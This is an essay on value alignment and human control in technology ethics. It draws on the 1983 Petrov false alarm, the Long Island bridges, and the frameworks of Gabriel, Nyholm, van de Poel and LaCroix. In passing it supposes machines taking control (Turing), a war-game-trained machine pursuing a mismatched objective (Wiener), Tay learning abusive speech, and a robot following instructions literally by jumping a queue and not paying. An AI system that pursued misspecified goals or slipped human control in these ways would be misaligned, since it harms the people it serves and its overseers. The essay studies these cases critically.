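# Value Alignment and Human Control of Technologies in Technology Ethics

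## Technologies, values and the two problems

Technology ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks how people ought to design, use and govern the things they build. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) traced the word "technology" from its definition as "industrial science" in the Webster's of 1909 to the 1970s, when people used it for tools, machines, methods, organizations and all of these together. Two problems recur throughout the field. The alignment problem is how to get a technology to serve the values it ought to serve. The control problem is how to keep people able to direct, correct or stop it. Both names are most familiar from research on artificial intelligence, but the problems also arise for much simpler machines. A Soviet false alarm in 1983 illustrates the difference between them.

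### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty that night in a bunker south of Moscow, where a crew used new satellites to watch for American missile launches. Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Four more alerts followed. The computers rated the warning's reliability as "highest", and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

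Petrov described what came next in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). His instructions were to report a strike to the military and political leadership, and the protocol based the decision on the computer readouts. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, but under the rules they were only a support service. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after twenty-three minutes, he knew he had been right.

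He had not known at the time that the alert was false, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50. The alert bothered him partly because it had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he doubted that a real target could do that in the time. He had also learned to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles made no sense as the start of a war.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet designers had pointed their satellites at American missile fields from a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray reflections. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected a great deal of sunlight into the sensors at the angle chosen to keep it out.

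Petrov may have saved the world, as people often say, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Forden and colleagues think the alerts may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that staff officers were calling him for more information. Forden and colleagues also find it unclear who could have ordered a launch. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden suggests that the Soviet command may also have been unwilling to start a war based on alerts from a new and unproven system.

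Two separate questions arise about that night. One is whether the warning system served the right ends. It was meant to give Soviet leaders more time to decide, perhaps thirty minutes where ground radar gave fifteen, which would help anyone who wants to avoid a mistaken war. That purpose was reasonable, but the system failed at it that night by giving them false evidence. If the "system" also includes the policy of retaliation that the satellites supported, the question is harder, because better sensors would not show whether that policy was worth serving.

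The other question is whether a person could still stop it. Petrov did, but it is unclear how secure that control was. The BBC describes his decision as a breach of his instructions. Forden and colleagues describe the bunker's task as validating warnings, in which case doubting one was part of his job. Petrov said both that he was doing his job and that the others on his team, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have raised the alarm. If he was right about them, human control that night depended on who was on duty.

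The outcome also depended on the mistake being implausible. Forden notes that the Soviet Union might have fired if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches. The American false alarm of November 1979 looked much worse, because someone had put a realistic training tape into the live warning computer and the screens showed a full Soviet strike. Yet officers at several command posts conferred at once, checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack, and cancelled the alert within minutes. They did not have to rely on an unusual man being on shift, because they had a second source of evidence and a procedure that made them look at it.

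### Values, norms and systems

A value is what makes something good or worth having, and so gives reason to favour it, whether or not anyone does, though this independence from what people actually favour is contentious. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, report two differing usages. Philosophers generally use "value" to mean what ought to be promoted in the world, such as justice, care or well-being. Batya Friedman and David Hendry, who work on methods for bringing values into design, offer a working definition closer to what is important to people in their lives, with a focus on ethics. Values in the second sense are easier to study, because researchers can ask people what is important to them. But people can care a great deal about things that are not good, such as racial segregation, and a technology that serves such a wish does not serve a value in the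 philosophers' sense.

Some things have instrumental value, which means they are good only as a means to something else. Fifteen extra minutes of warning, for example, are valuable because of what leaders might do with them, and are harmful if leaders use them to launch by mistake. The lives at stake have non-instrumental value, which means they are good in themselves.

A norm is a rule or aim that says what respecting or promoting a value requires. The norm "Decide by the computer readouts" presumably had a sensible rationale, since a country that fears a surprise attack does not want its response to depend on one officer's nerves. On 26 September, following the norm conflicted with the value behind it, and Petrov acted on the value. Rules for machines and their operators can generally fail in this way, because whoever writes them has to guess the circumstances in which people will apply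 them.

The hardware alone does not explain the danger or the rescue. Both came from a satellite, a computer, an officer and a protocol working together. A sociotechnical system consists of devices, the people who use them and the rules those people follow. Whether one assesses the device or the whole system matters for both problems, because a system can be likely to kill people even when its sensor works perfectly, and it can also catch the fault when a sensor fails.

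An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions that further some goal. A hammer is not an agent, a thermostat barely is, and a program that learns to play Go clearly is. Gabriel and Ghazavi leave open whether such systems really have goals and intentions, and claim only that treating them as if they did is the most useful way to understand their behaviour. According to them, the more capable agents are distinguished by their ability to learn new responses to what they take in, including some that surprise their designers. The Soviet computers were agents in a thin sense at most. They could raise an alarm, but engineers later had to modify the hardware and software to filter out sunlight.

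### Why there are two problems

Writers on AI often combine alignment and control. Gabriel and Ghazavi treat aligning AI systems with human values and guaranteeing that they remain amenable to human control as a single challenge. Nick Bostrom, who writes about machines far more intelligent than people, discusses alignment as one way of controlling them. The idea is that a machine is under our control to the extent that it pursues our goals. Marcus Arvan's *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* treats alignment and control as two related problems. That seems the better choice, because a system could pursue what people want without their being able to redirect it, and they would need to redirect it if they changed their minds or had misjudged what it was pursuing.

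The clearest proof that the two are distinct is that a technology can have either without the other. Take a car's airbag. It inflates within a fraction of a second of a crash, much too fast for anyone in the car to have a say, and it generally does what the people in the car would want. That is alignment without control, at least at the moment of use. (Engineers can redesign the airbag and a mechanic can disconnect it, so control exists earlier on. When people have control is often as important as whether they have it.)

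Suppose that a secret police force runs a wiretapping network. Its officers choose the targets, read the transcripts and can switch off any tap whenever they like. They have nearly ideal control over the network, and they use it for persecution. Making it easier to direct would make things worse. People who call for "human control" tend not to specify which humans should have it, and in this case the problem is entirely who has it.

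During the 1979 alarm, the American satellites were both value-aligned and under human control. They gave the officers accurate information, which served the goal of avoiding an accidental war, and the officers could decide whether to act on it.

A bottle factory imagined by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) has neither value alignment nor human control. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity. It fills the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, and he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory presumably has an off switch, but the switch gives the owner little control because he has no sign that he should use it.

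The Petrov incident most resembles the wiretap case because in both, the system worked against the purpose it should have served, but a person could still intervene. In Petrov's case, however, the fault was unintentional and human control was fragile.

### Turing, Wiener and Winner

The fear that machines might take over is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* identifies a turning point in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that bans machines because its people are convinced by an argument that a race of machines will otherwise displace humanity. Early in the history of computing, Alan Turing (1951) raised the same possibility in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should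 have to expect the machines to take control". His remark concerns who ends up in charge, which is a separate question from whether the machines' purposes would be good.

Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, brought the purposes of machines into the discussion. A checkers program of the time could learn to beat the person who had written it after ten to twenty hours of play and training, so machines could already do things their makers had not foreseen. Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand whatever such a machine did, but perhaps only long after the task was over, when criticism would be useless. Acting well depends on feedback that arrives in time for us to adjust. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because his limbs send back no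 sense of their position. This led to his famous conclusion that if we use a machine we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, we must make certain beforehand that the aim we have built into it is "the purpose which we really desire".

Later authors, including Gabriel and Ghazavi, often quote the sentence without Wiener's reason, which is that the action is so fast and irrevocable that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete. That reason connects the two problems, because the less able people are to watch a machine and stop it in time, the closer to right its purpose has to be from the start.

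His most alarming example was a machine that learns from war games when to press the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from games because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Petrov's satellites were cruder, but the worry about speed also applies to them.

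Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both as intelligent and as obedient as we like. He compared the wish for such a machine to a slaveholder's wish for a clever and compliant slave, and thought both contradictory. The analogy is weaker than he thought, because a slave resists partly to protect a life of his own, and it isn't obvious that an efficient machine must have anything similar. Still, it is an early suggestion that the traits which make a machine good at serving us may also make it hard to overrule.

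Winner examined the recurring idea in political thought that technology as a whole, rather than any single machine, has escaped human control. He saw this mainly as a problem of understanding. Modern technical systems had become so large and intricate that they kept baffling the people who lived among them, and more data would not help much, because "what we lack is our bearings". He was impatient with what he considered facile talk about whether technology accords with "human values".

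One of his ideas, which he called reverse adaptation, gives some support to that impatience. Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, explains it as the process by which people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have. If that happens, a technology can come to match what people want because it has changed what they want. Anyone who measures alignment by people's present wishes would then count that technology as aligned. This is a good reason to define value as what is worth favouring rather than what people currently favour, though that definition leaves open the difficult question of who should judge.

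### Bringing the two problems together

For a long time, separate groups worked on these questions. The philosophers and social critics who wrote about technology in the twentieth century tended to treat it as a monolithic force, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and were mostly gloomy about it. From the early 1990s, the value sensitive design movement tried to bring moral concerns into the making of particular products. AI researchers took up Wiener's warning as a technical problem about objectives. Gabriel and Ghazavi try to connect these lines of work. They argue that AI raises old questions about technology and values, but also adds new difficulties because it can act more independently than earlier artefacts.

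Sven Nyholm's textbook *This is Technology Ethics* (2023) goes further and treats both problems as part of technology ethics in general. In a single chapter, Nyholm begins with Petrov's false alarm, sorts cases of alignment and misalignment by the kind of value involved, and then discusses control and whether it is itself a value. The philosopher Tobias Flattery, who reviewed the book after teaching from it, lists the chapter's examples: driverless cars, robot companions and autonomous weapons, but also nuclear missiles, car seats and soap dispensers.

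Flattery's reservation was that a chapter ranging as far as soap dispensers may disappoint most people who know the phrase "the alignment problem", since they take it to mean the problem of AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, and with good reason given the stakes. He did not press the point, because he agrees that alignment is a concern for most or all technologies and a teacher can always assign further reading. The wide scope also has some merit because arguments about superintelligent machines must rely heavily on hypothetical cases, while people can study the histories of missile-warning systems and car seats to check what went wrong.

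## Whether a technology can carry values

Someone who calls a car seat or a missile-warning system misaligned is criticizing the technology as well as the people who use it. That criticism makes sense only if a technology can have a connection with values that doesn't come entirely from its users. Many people doubt that it can, since the same knife can be used to peel an orange for a starving person or to kill an innocent one.

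### The neutrality thesis

According to the neutrality thesis, technology is morally neutral, and value lies only in people and how they use it. Explicit defences are rare. The philosopher Heyndels names one clear exception, a 2014 article by Joseph Pitt that takes its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

Pitt takes values to be motivators that move people to act. Every decision involves them, so an engineer's values affect a design from beginning to end. But values have no empirical characteristics by which anyone could identify them in an object. Pitt concludes that although people build things with ends in mind, their values are not in the things they build.

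The argument that technologies cannot carry values rests mostly on the idea that values are motivators. A motive needs someone to have it, so if values are motives, no gun or bridge contains one. But if a value is what gives people reason to favour something, the argument fails, because objects can give people reasons. A beautiful painting gives us reason to admire it, though paint has no motives. The lack of a directly observable sign of value in an object does not settle the question either. Nobody can see a ladder's safety the way they can see its colour, but anyone can test whether the rungs hold.

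An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies notes that the neutrality thesis comforts inventors and engineers because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for the harm their creations do. The essay answers the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" by pointing out that guns make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. A defender of neutrality can accept this, since it is a claim about causes, and add that guns also make it easier to rescue hostages. Anyone who thinks that a gun carries a value has to explain which of its many possible effects count, and why.

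### The Long Island bridges

The best-known case against neutrality is Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges in and around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, put some two hundred low overpasses across the parkways of Long Island. Winner argued that he did this to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach Jones Beach. Winner also claimed more broadly that some technologies, such as nuclear power, require or favour particular power relations however people design the details. But Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found the bridges to be the essay's only immediately plausible case of someone deliberately building a social order into an object.

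If the story is true, it is a problem for the neutrality thesis. The drivers who used the parkways need not have wanted to exclude anyone, and there was nothing wrong with driving to the beach, so the exclusion cannot be attributed to the users or their actions. Pitt could attribute it to Moses instead, but the bridges were still too low after Moses lost power and died.

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). Joerges found that Caro had based the story on two conversations, at least one of them almost half a century after the event. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked closely with Moses, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, told Caro that he had noticed a low bridge while driving, bought a yardstick, measured the next bridge at eleven feet at the curb and realized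 what Moses had done. Koppelman only inferred the motive from the height of the bridge, so Shapiro was the only source of evidence for it.

Joerges thought Moses was an "undemocratic scoundrel" but did not believe the story. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and trucks, because their builders saw them as long parks with a pleasant drive through the middle. So Moses could hardly have let buses in, and raising the bridges would have been expensive. The historian Kenneth Jackson gave the Washington Post a similar explanation, in an article excerpted in History News Network's *Fact Check*. Jackson's source was Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges, who attributed their height to cost.

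The ban on buses is a weaker objection than it seems. Caro recalled Shapiro explaining the bridges by saying that a law can always be changed, but a bridge is very hard to tear down once it is up. If that was the reasoning, the bridges were built in case a later, more generous government lifted the ban, so we would expect the ban to exist.

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, also doubted the story at first. In the article reprinted in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, he accepted that Moses was a bigot but pointed out that Moses also gave Harlem a glorious public pool. He then compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time. Braverman (2017) reports in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* that the Moses bridges had an average clearance of 2.73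 metres, against 3.08 and 3.13 metres on comparable parkways. According to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, four of them were under eight feet (about 2.4 metres). Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right.

The measurements are evidence against the idea that Moses just did what every parks commissioner did. They don't establish his motive, and cost may still be the explanation, though that would leave unexplained why Moses economized so much more than the other builders. Shapiro's account is probably true, but it is one man's recollection.

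It is also unclear how many people the bridges kept from the beach. Joerges notes that Long Island had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads. Moses vetoed a branch line to Jones Beach, but in a 1951 report he called the 80-cent one-way fare a major deterrent that drove low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island.

### Designing for a value

Whatever Moses intended, a bus that is too tall will hit the bridge. So does his intention matter to whether the bridge carries a value? Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, proposed a definition on which it does. An artefact embodies a value if:

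- its designers designed it for that value;
- using it is conducive to that value, in appropriate circumstances;
- and it is conducive to the value because they designed it for that value.

"Using it" here means using it properly, according to the artefact's use plan. Designers communicate this plan to users to explain how to achieve certain goals with the artefact. The use plan for a bread knife, for example, involves cutting bread.

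A sea dike meets all the conditions. Engineers design it to protect people from flooding, and if they build it well, it does so because of its design. It therefore embodies safety. A bread knife is effective for killing people, but its makers didn't design it for that, so it doesn't embody the disvalue of killing. The makers of a badly designed pacemaker intended it to improve the patient's well-being, but it doesn't, so it doesn't embody that value.

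The requirement that the effect come about because of the design rules out lucky coincidences. Suppose someone makes charms to protect hikers from evil spirits, and makes them bright orange because she has a lot of orange thread. Hunters can now see the hikers more easily. She designed the charms for safety, and wearing them as intended does make people safer, but only because the thread she had happened to be orange.

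On this definition, whether the bridges embody exclusion depends partly on the historical dispute about Moses. They do if Shapiro was right and the bridges were an obstacle to the people Moses wanted to exclude, but not if their low height was only a way of saving money, even if the same people stayed at home.

### Intended, embodied and realized values

The definition distinguishes embodied values from intended values, which the designers aimed for, and from realized values, which come about when people use the technology. The pacemaker has an intended value that it does not embody. A sound dike embodies safety, but that value is not realized if someone leaves a gate open and the town floods.

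Van de Poel argues that reasons for judging a technology good or bad should come from the technology and the way it is meant to work, rather than from its designers' intentions or its results. His argument draws on what philosophers call the wrong kind of reasons problem. Someone who has promised a vase to a friend has a reason to protect it from thieves, but that reason comes from the promise and would hold even if the vase were hideous. Similarly, good intentions may be a reason to think well of the people who made the pacemaker, but they are no reason to want one. Results can also mislead. A fatal crash does not prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, because the conditions may have been exceptional or someone may have misused the car.

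There is also a practical reason, which is that nobody knows the realized values until a technology is in use, and designers would like to know sooner whether they have succeeded. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, suggests having people use a prototype according to its use plan and checking whether the intended value results. Designers can also try unintended uses to find out how much misuse the design can tolerate.

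When a technology turns out badly, comparing the three kinds of value helps to identify what needs to change, and van de Poel describes three feedback loops. If the design embodies the intended value but the results are poor, it may be enough to change how people use it, for example by making sure that someone closes the gate in the dike. If the design never embodied the intended value, better use will not help, and the designers have to change the design, as with the pacemaker. If the problem is a side effect that nobody foresaw, the designers may have to revise their aims. For instance, when an AI system unexpectedly discriminates, they may need to add fair treatment to the values they design for.

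Failures do not always fit into one loop. Products that use less energy are also cheaper to run, so people may use them more and cancel out the saving. Van de Poel calls this the rebound effect. The users have done nothing wrong, and the product is as efficient as its designers promised. One could blame the use, the design or an aim that was too narrow, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

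### Bias that nobody intended

Joerges quotes the sociologist Bruno Latour as writing that automatic door closers discriminate against very small and very old people, furniture removers and anyone carrying packages. The designers presumably did not intend this discrimination. If embodied values have to be intended, many biases of this kind will not count as embodied.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, discuss a more serious example, an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker. Lambrecht and Tucker placed an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, worded to be gender-neutral, on a social network. Whenever a user loaded a page, an algorithm held an auction to decide which advertisement to show, taking into account each advertiser's bid and the estimated chance that the user would click. Fewer women than men saw the job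 advertisement, a result that could arise without anyone intending it. Young women are a prized audience for people selling products, so it costs more to reach them, and other advertisers outbid Lambrecht and Tucker.

On Kroes and van de Poel's definition, the system doesn't embody gender bias, because no one designed it for that. Van de Poel admits that such a verdict may seem mistaken. He gives the example of a recommender system that its makers built to serve customers but that steadily encourages echo chambers. Still, he doesn't want to drop designers' intentions from the definition, because then the bread knife would embody killing, and nearly everything would embody nearly every value that someone could use it for or against.

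His solution is to say that such a system fails to embody a positive value, like fairness, and that its designers become obliged to correct this. He borrows Winner's remark that unintended consequences are usually "not not intended", meaning that nobody took the trouble to rule them out. That may be excusable at first, but once the harm keeps recurring, designers can no longer excuse it by saying they didn't mean it.

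This seems to get the obligation right but to describe the fault too weakly. A hammer also fails to embody fairness, yet it doesn't need to be redesigned. The complaint about the auction is that it regularly produces an unfair result, which the phrase "fails to embody fairness" leaves out.

Michael Klenk's affordance account avoids the problem because it does not rely on designers' intentions. An affordance is a possibility for action that something offers, and on Klenk's account artefacts make certain actions more likely in given circumstances. A knife's handle makes it easy to grip, which makes a cook more likely to chop with it. Affordances depend on the object's own properties and on things outside it, including how people respond. Klenk thinks artefacts come to embody values because we have reason to value (or, presumably, to oppose) some of these affordances.

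Klenk objects that relying on intentions makes it hard to know which values a technology embodies and leaves no room for those values to change. The Long Island bridges illustrate the first problem. Historians have argued for decades about what one man intended, and measuring the bridges has only partly settled the question.

Klenk's approach makes the bread knife a problem again, because the knife does afford killing. Klenk can reply that in most kitchens it makes chopping much more likely and murder hardly more likely, but then degrees matter. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2022) considers Klenk's version insufficient, partly for this sort of reason, and argues that we should ask whether an affordance is meaningful and then grade it by its force. A bridge with eight feet of clearance strongly constrains a tall bus, but how strongly it constrains a family without a car depends on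 the trains, the fares and whether the law would have allowed the bus onto the parkway anyway.

Which account is better depends partly on what one wants to know. Someone deciding whether to tolerate the advertising auction should care about what it makes likely, regardless of who intended it, while someone judging Moses needs to know what he was trying to do. Reserving "embodied value" for what designers achieve on purpose is useful because designers can take credit for that and clients can ask them to deliver it. Under this definition, however, a technology that embodies no bad values may still do a lot of harm.

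### Values made in use

Johnson and Verdicchio think the idea of putting values into things is mistaken. They define a value as something that a person or group regards as important, and they note that people keep reinterpreting their values. Respect for persons, for instance, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Johnson and Verdicchio favour the co-production view, on which technology and society continually shape each other. They think values remain in people, who attribute them to a technology because of what it does and how that affects things they care about.

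Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of Tay, a program that Microsoft built to chat with people on Twitter and pick up common habits of speech. In less than a day, after a coordinated effort by internet trolls, it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that one might call Tay racist, but they locate the racism in a system that included the people it learned from, not in the code. They also doubt that better code alone could have fixed the problem, because Microsoft would have needed detailed, current knowledge of a society's attitudes and some control over who talked to Tay.

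They illustrate this objection to van de Poel with Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, which its designers intended to defend Israeli lives. Suppose that it intercepts every missile until Hamas finds a tactic that gets through, such as firing very large salvos or missiles with very short flight times. If the system then stopped embodying the defence of Israeli lives, it would seem that Hamas had removed that value without changing the code, which would be odd.

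Van de Poel has a partial answer. A dike still embodies safety when a freak storm overtops it, because it protects people in appropriate circumstances, even though the value was not realized in that storm. The same is true of an air defence system defeated by an unusual attack. But if every later attack used the new tactic, it would be hard to keep calling the old circumstances appropriate. At some point the system would no longer be conducive to defending anyone, and it would no longer embody that value, even though its hardware and software had not changed. This is a real concession to Johnson and Verdicchio, because it makes what a technology embodies depend partly on what other people do.

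Their other arguments are less persuasive. They observe that people in different positions see the Iron Dome as protection, as a tool of hegemony or as an obstacle to peace. That settles the matter only if values are whatever people regard as important, because if values give us reasons, we can still ask which of these people are right. They also object to Klenk that affordances can't be in an object because they are relations between the object and a user. But many ordinary properties of objects involve a relation to something else. We call a mushroom poisonous, for example, even though it is poisonous only to creatures with a certain metabolism.

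Van de Poel thinks values can lie outside an AI system's code as well as in it. Sociotechnical systems usually consist of devices, people and rules (which he calls institutions). He treats an AI system as a sociotechnical system that also contains artificial agents and technical norms, which are rules in code that regulate those agents. Institutions can embody values just as dikes can. The rule that people in the Netherlands drive on the right embodies traffic safety, because lawmakers designed it for safety and it works when everyone follows it. People have values but don't embody them, because nobody designed people. They can also depart from the roles the system's designers gave them, which may defeat the designers' purpose or, as with Petrov, rescue it.

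People rarely design such a system as a whole, and most grow out of earlier systems. Van de Poel therefore relaxes the definition, so that a system embodies a value if it is conducive to that value because of components that people designed for that value. The other components need not embody the value, and the operators need not care about it. Someone can then introduce a value into an existing system by changing one part, and a rule is often the best part to change.

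### Systems that adapt themselves

Unlike a dike, which can crack or sink but can't learn, an artificial agent might become less safe because of what it learns. According to van de Poel, an agent disembodies a value if it once embodied that value but then adapts so that it is no longer conducive to it under normal circumstances. This can happen without anyone damaging, misusing or redesigning the agent, even when it adapts as its designers intended.

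The same ability can also preserve a value. A dike can't respond when the sea level rises, whereas an adaptive system may find a new way to keep people safe in conditions its designers didn't foresee. Whether a system loses or preserves a value depends on its design. Van de Poel distinguishes agents that designers build top-down, from an ethical theory or a set of values, from agents that acquire values bottom-up from their surroundings. Top-down agents typically embody some values at the start, which they can then lose, while bottom-up agents embody none at first and may learn disvalues as readily as values. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, some of whom set out to teach it abuse. It seems to have been closer to the bottom-up kind, at least in its manner of speaking, so it is doubtful that it lost any value it had embodied.

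The definition is awkward for systems that learn, because they can lose an embodied value without anyone intending it but can gain one only if someone designs for it. A bottom-up system that learned to be scrupulously fair would still not embody fairness until its designers noticed, approved and made fairness part of the design. Klenk's account treats gain and loss alike, because it depends on what the system makes likely now. It suits learning systems better in this respect, though designers get no credit under it for making fairness a requirement from the beginning.

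The result of the prototype test can also become outdated if the system learns. Passing shows that the design embodied the intended value at the time of the test. People therefore have to keep checking what the system does in use and redesign it when necessary, or restrict in advance how far it can adapt.

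## What it means for a technology to be aligned with values

The same technology can serve one value and damage another, so calling it "aligned" means little unless we know what it is aligned with. Imagine a library whose wheelchair lift is at the back, next to the bins. The lift may get wheelchair users to the reading room as quickly as a ramp at the front door would, but they could still reasonably object to being sent round the back while everyone else walks in at the front.

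### Nyholm's four categories

Nyholm sorts such cases with two distinctions. A technology can be aligned or misaligned with a value, and the value can be instrumental or non-instrumental. That makes four categories, each of which has plain and AI examples:

| | Plain technology | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental alignment | A seat belt that saves lives | A driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers |
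| Instrumental misalignment | Car safety features that protect men better than women | A hospital program that puts urgent patients at the back of the queue |
| Non-instrumental alignment | A ramp at the front door, which treats visitors as equals | A robot companion, if it can be a real friend |
| Non-instrumental misalignment | A lift next to the bins | A lifelike humanoid robot that its owner controls completely |

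Schmidt (2024), in *Book review*, quotes Nyholm's car safety example and welcomes it as a case of an ordinary technology in a book mostly about digital ones. If designers model safety features on male drivers, women may get less protection in a crash. The features are still a means to safety, but a worse one for some people than for others, so a car can belong in different categories depending on who is driving.

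Examples of the non-instrumental categories are harder to find, because people build most technologies as means to an end. A robot that relieves loneliness has instrumental value. To have non-instrumental value, it would have to offer something good in itself, such as friendship, and many people doubt that a robot can. Nyholm discusses robot companions under both alignment and misalignment. He also discusses autonomous weapons in connection with non-instrumental value. They might raise such questions because someone may think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

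Nyholm (2022) argues in *A new control problem* that wanting complete control over a humanoid robot may represent something bad in itself, or at least be in poor taste, even if the robot feels nothing. Wanting complete control over another person is wrong, and a robot that looks and acts like a person can symbolize one. This objection seems fairly weak, because the symbolism probably shouldn't decide the matter if complete control made the robot much safer.

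Flattery admired Nyholm's distinctions but feared that most non-expert readers would lose interest. The distinctions are worth making because different faults need different remedies. The library lift, for example, is instrumentally aligned but non-instrumentally misaligned, and making it faster would do nothing about the bins.

The categories don't determine which ends are good. If "instrumentally aligned" meant only that a technology works well for its users, a wiretapping network that works well for the secret police would qualify. We also need to know what should guide a technology's behavior when its user's wishes are harmful or mistaken.

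### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. In easy cases, aligning with any of them leads to the same action, which may be why people use the words interchangeably.

Different meanings of alignment can call for different actions, as in this more complicated version of an errand from Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a blog post about an AI assistant that collects its owner's medication from the pharmacy. Suppose that Maria tells her household robot to fetch her usual sleeping pills as fast as it can. She says she has given up smoking, but on every recent trip she has bought cigarettes at the kiosk next door. She doesn't know that her usual pills are dangerous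 with the heart medicine she has just started taking. The pharmacy has one packet left of a safer kind, but the next man in the queue needs it more than she does.

If a robot is told to fetch something as quickly as possible and follows the instruction literally, it will push past the queue and leave without paying, because paying takes time. Gabriel compares this literalism to King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Gabriel also reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that machines should not follow instructions this literally.

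If the robot does what Maria intends, it waits its turn, pays and brings back the usual pills. Gabriel notes that even this is difficult, because the robot may need to understand a good deal about language, culture and institutions to know what she left unsaid. But Maria's intention rests on a mistake, so the robot brings her a dangerous combination of drugs. A robot that did whatever its user intended would also help someone who intended to poison a neighbour.

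Revealed preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows. A robot that follows them brings Maria the pills and a packet of cigarettes. This approach has the advantage of using data a machine can get, and welfare economists have studied it thoroughly. However, many sets of preferences could explain the same behaviour. Maria may buy cigarettes because she likes smoking or because she likes the man at the kiosk. Gabriel's deeper worry is that it isn't obvious why revealed preferences should guide the robot at all. People choose things that harm them, sometimes because of addiction, and some want to harm others. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want less than they deserve.

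Maria's informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. She would then want the safer pills. It is less clear whether she would still want the cigarettes, because "rational" here means only that she is good at choosing means to her ends. David Hume thought this was compatible with any end, including self-harm. If she would still want to smoke after learning everything about the risks, the robot would buy the cigarettes. Some philosophers think rationality also requires worthwhile ends, but they disagree about which ends those are.

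A robot that serves Maria's interests does what is objectively best for her, so it takes the safer pills and skips the kiosk. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about rationality, since most accept that well-being includes health, security, education and relationships. The man in the queue is a problem for this approach, because taking the last packet is in Maria's interest but she may not be entitled to it.

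Finally, a robot aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this. On many moral views it would leave the packet for the man and ask the pharmacist what else Maria could take. It might also buy her cigarettes if she asked for them, on the principle that adults may take risks with their own health.

Gabriel favours values partly because moral principles can make room for the other targets, for example by having the robot follow instructions within certain limits. But he concedes that in practice people could only align a system with beliefs about value, not with value itself. Such beliefs can be wrong. A robot aligned with a belief in racial segregation, for example, would make black customers wait. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

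### LaCroix's structural definition

Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, thinks it more useful to ask when misalignment tends to arise than which values are correct. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, who may not do it as the principal would wish. According to LaCroix's structural definition, a value alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and at least one of these conditions holds:

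- the system's objective function, the mathematical statement of what it optimizes, does not match the person's true objective;
- the person and the system have different information.

Misalignment varies along three axes, which LaCroix calls objectives, information and principals. His main example, software that predicts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there, has a fault in its objective. The purpose, charitably understood, is to reduce crime. But nobody can observe future crime, so the software learns from past arrests, which are a better measure of what the police did than of how much crime there was. Neighbourhoods that the police have patrolled heavily produce more arrests, so the software sends more officers back to them.

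Problems on the information axis make this worse, because the people who live in those neighbourhoods have the least access to the system and the least chance of correcting it. The principals axis concerns whose goals count. The police, the developers and the residents may want different things, and a perfect measure of crime would not make them agree on the number of patrols. Improving one axis can also make another worse, as when consulting more groups makes it harder to write down a single objective.

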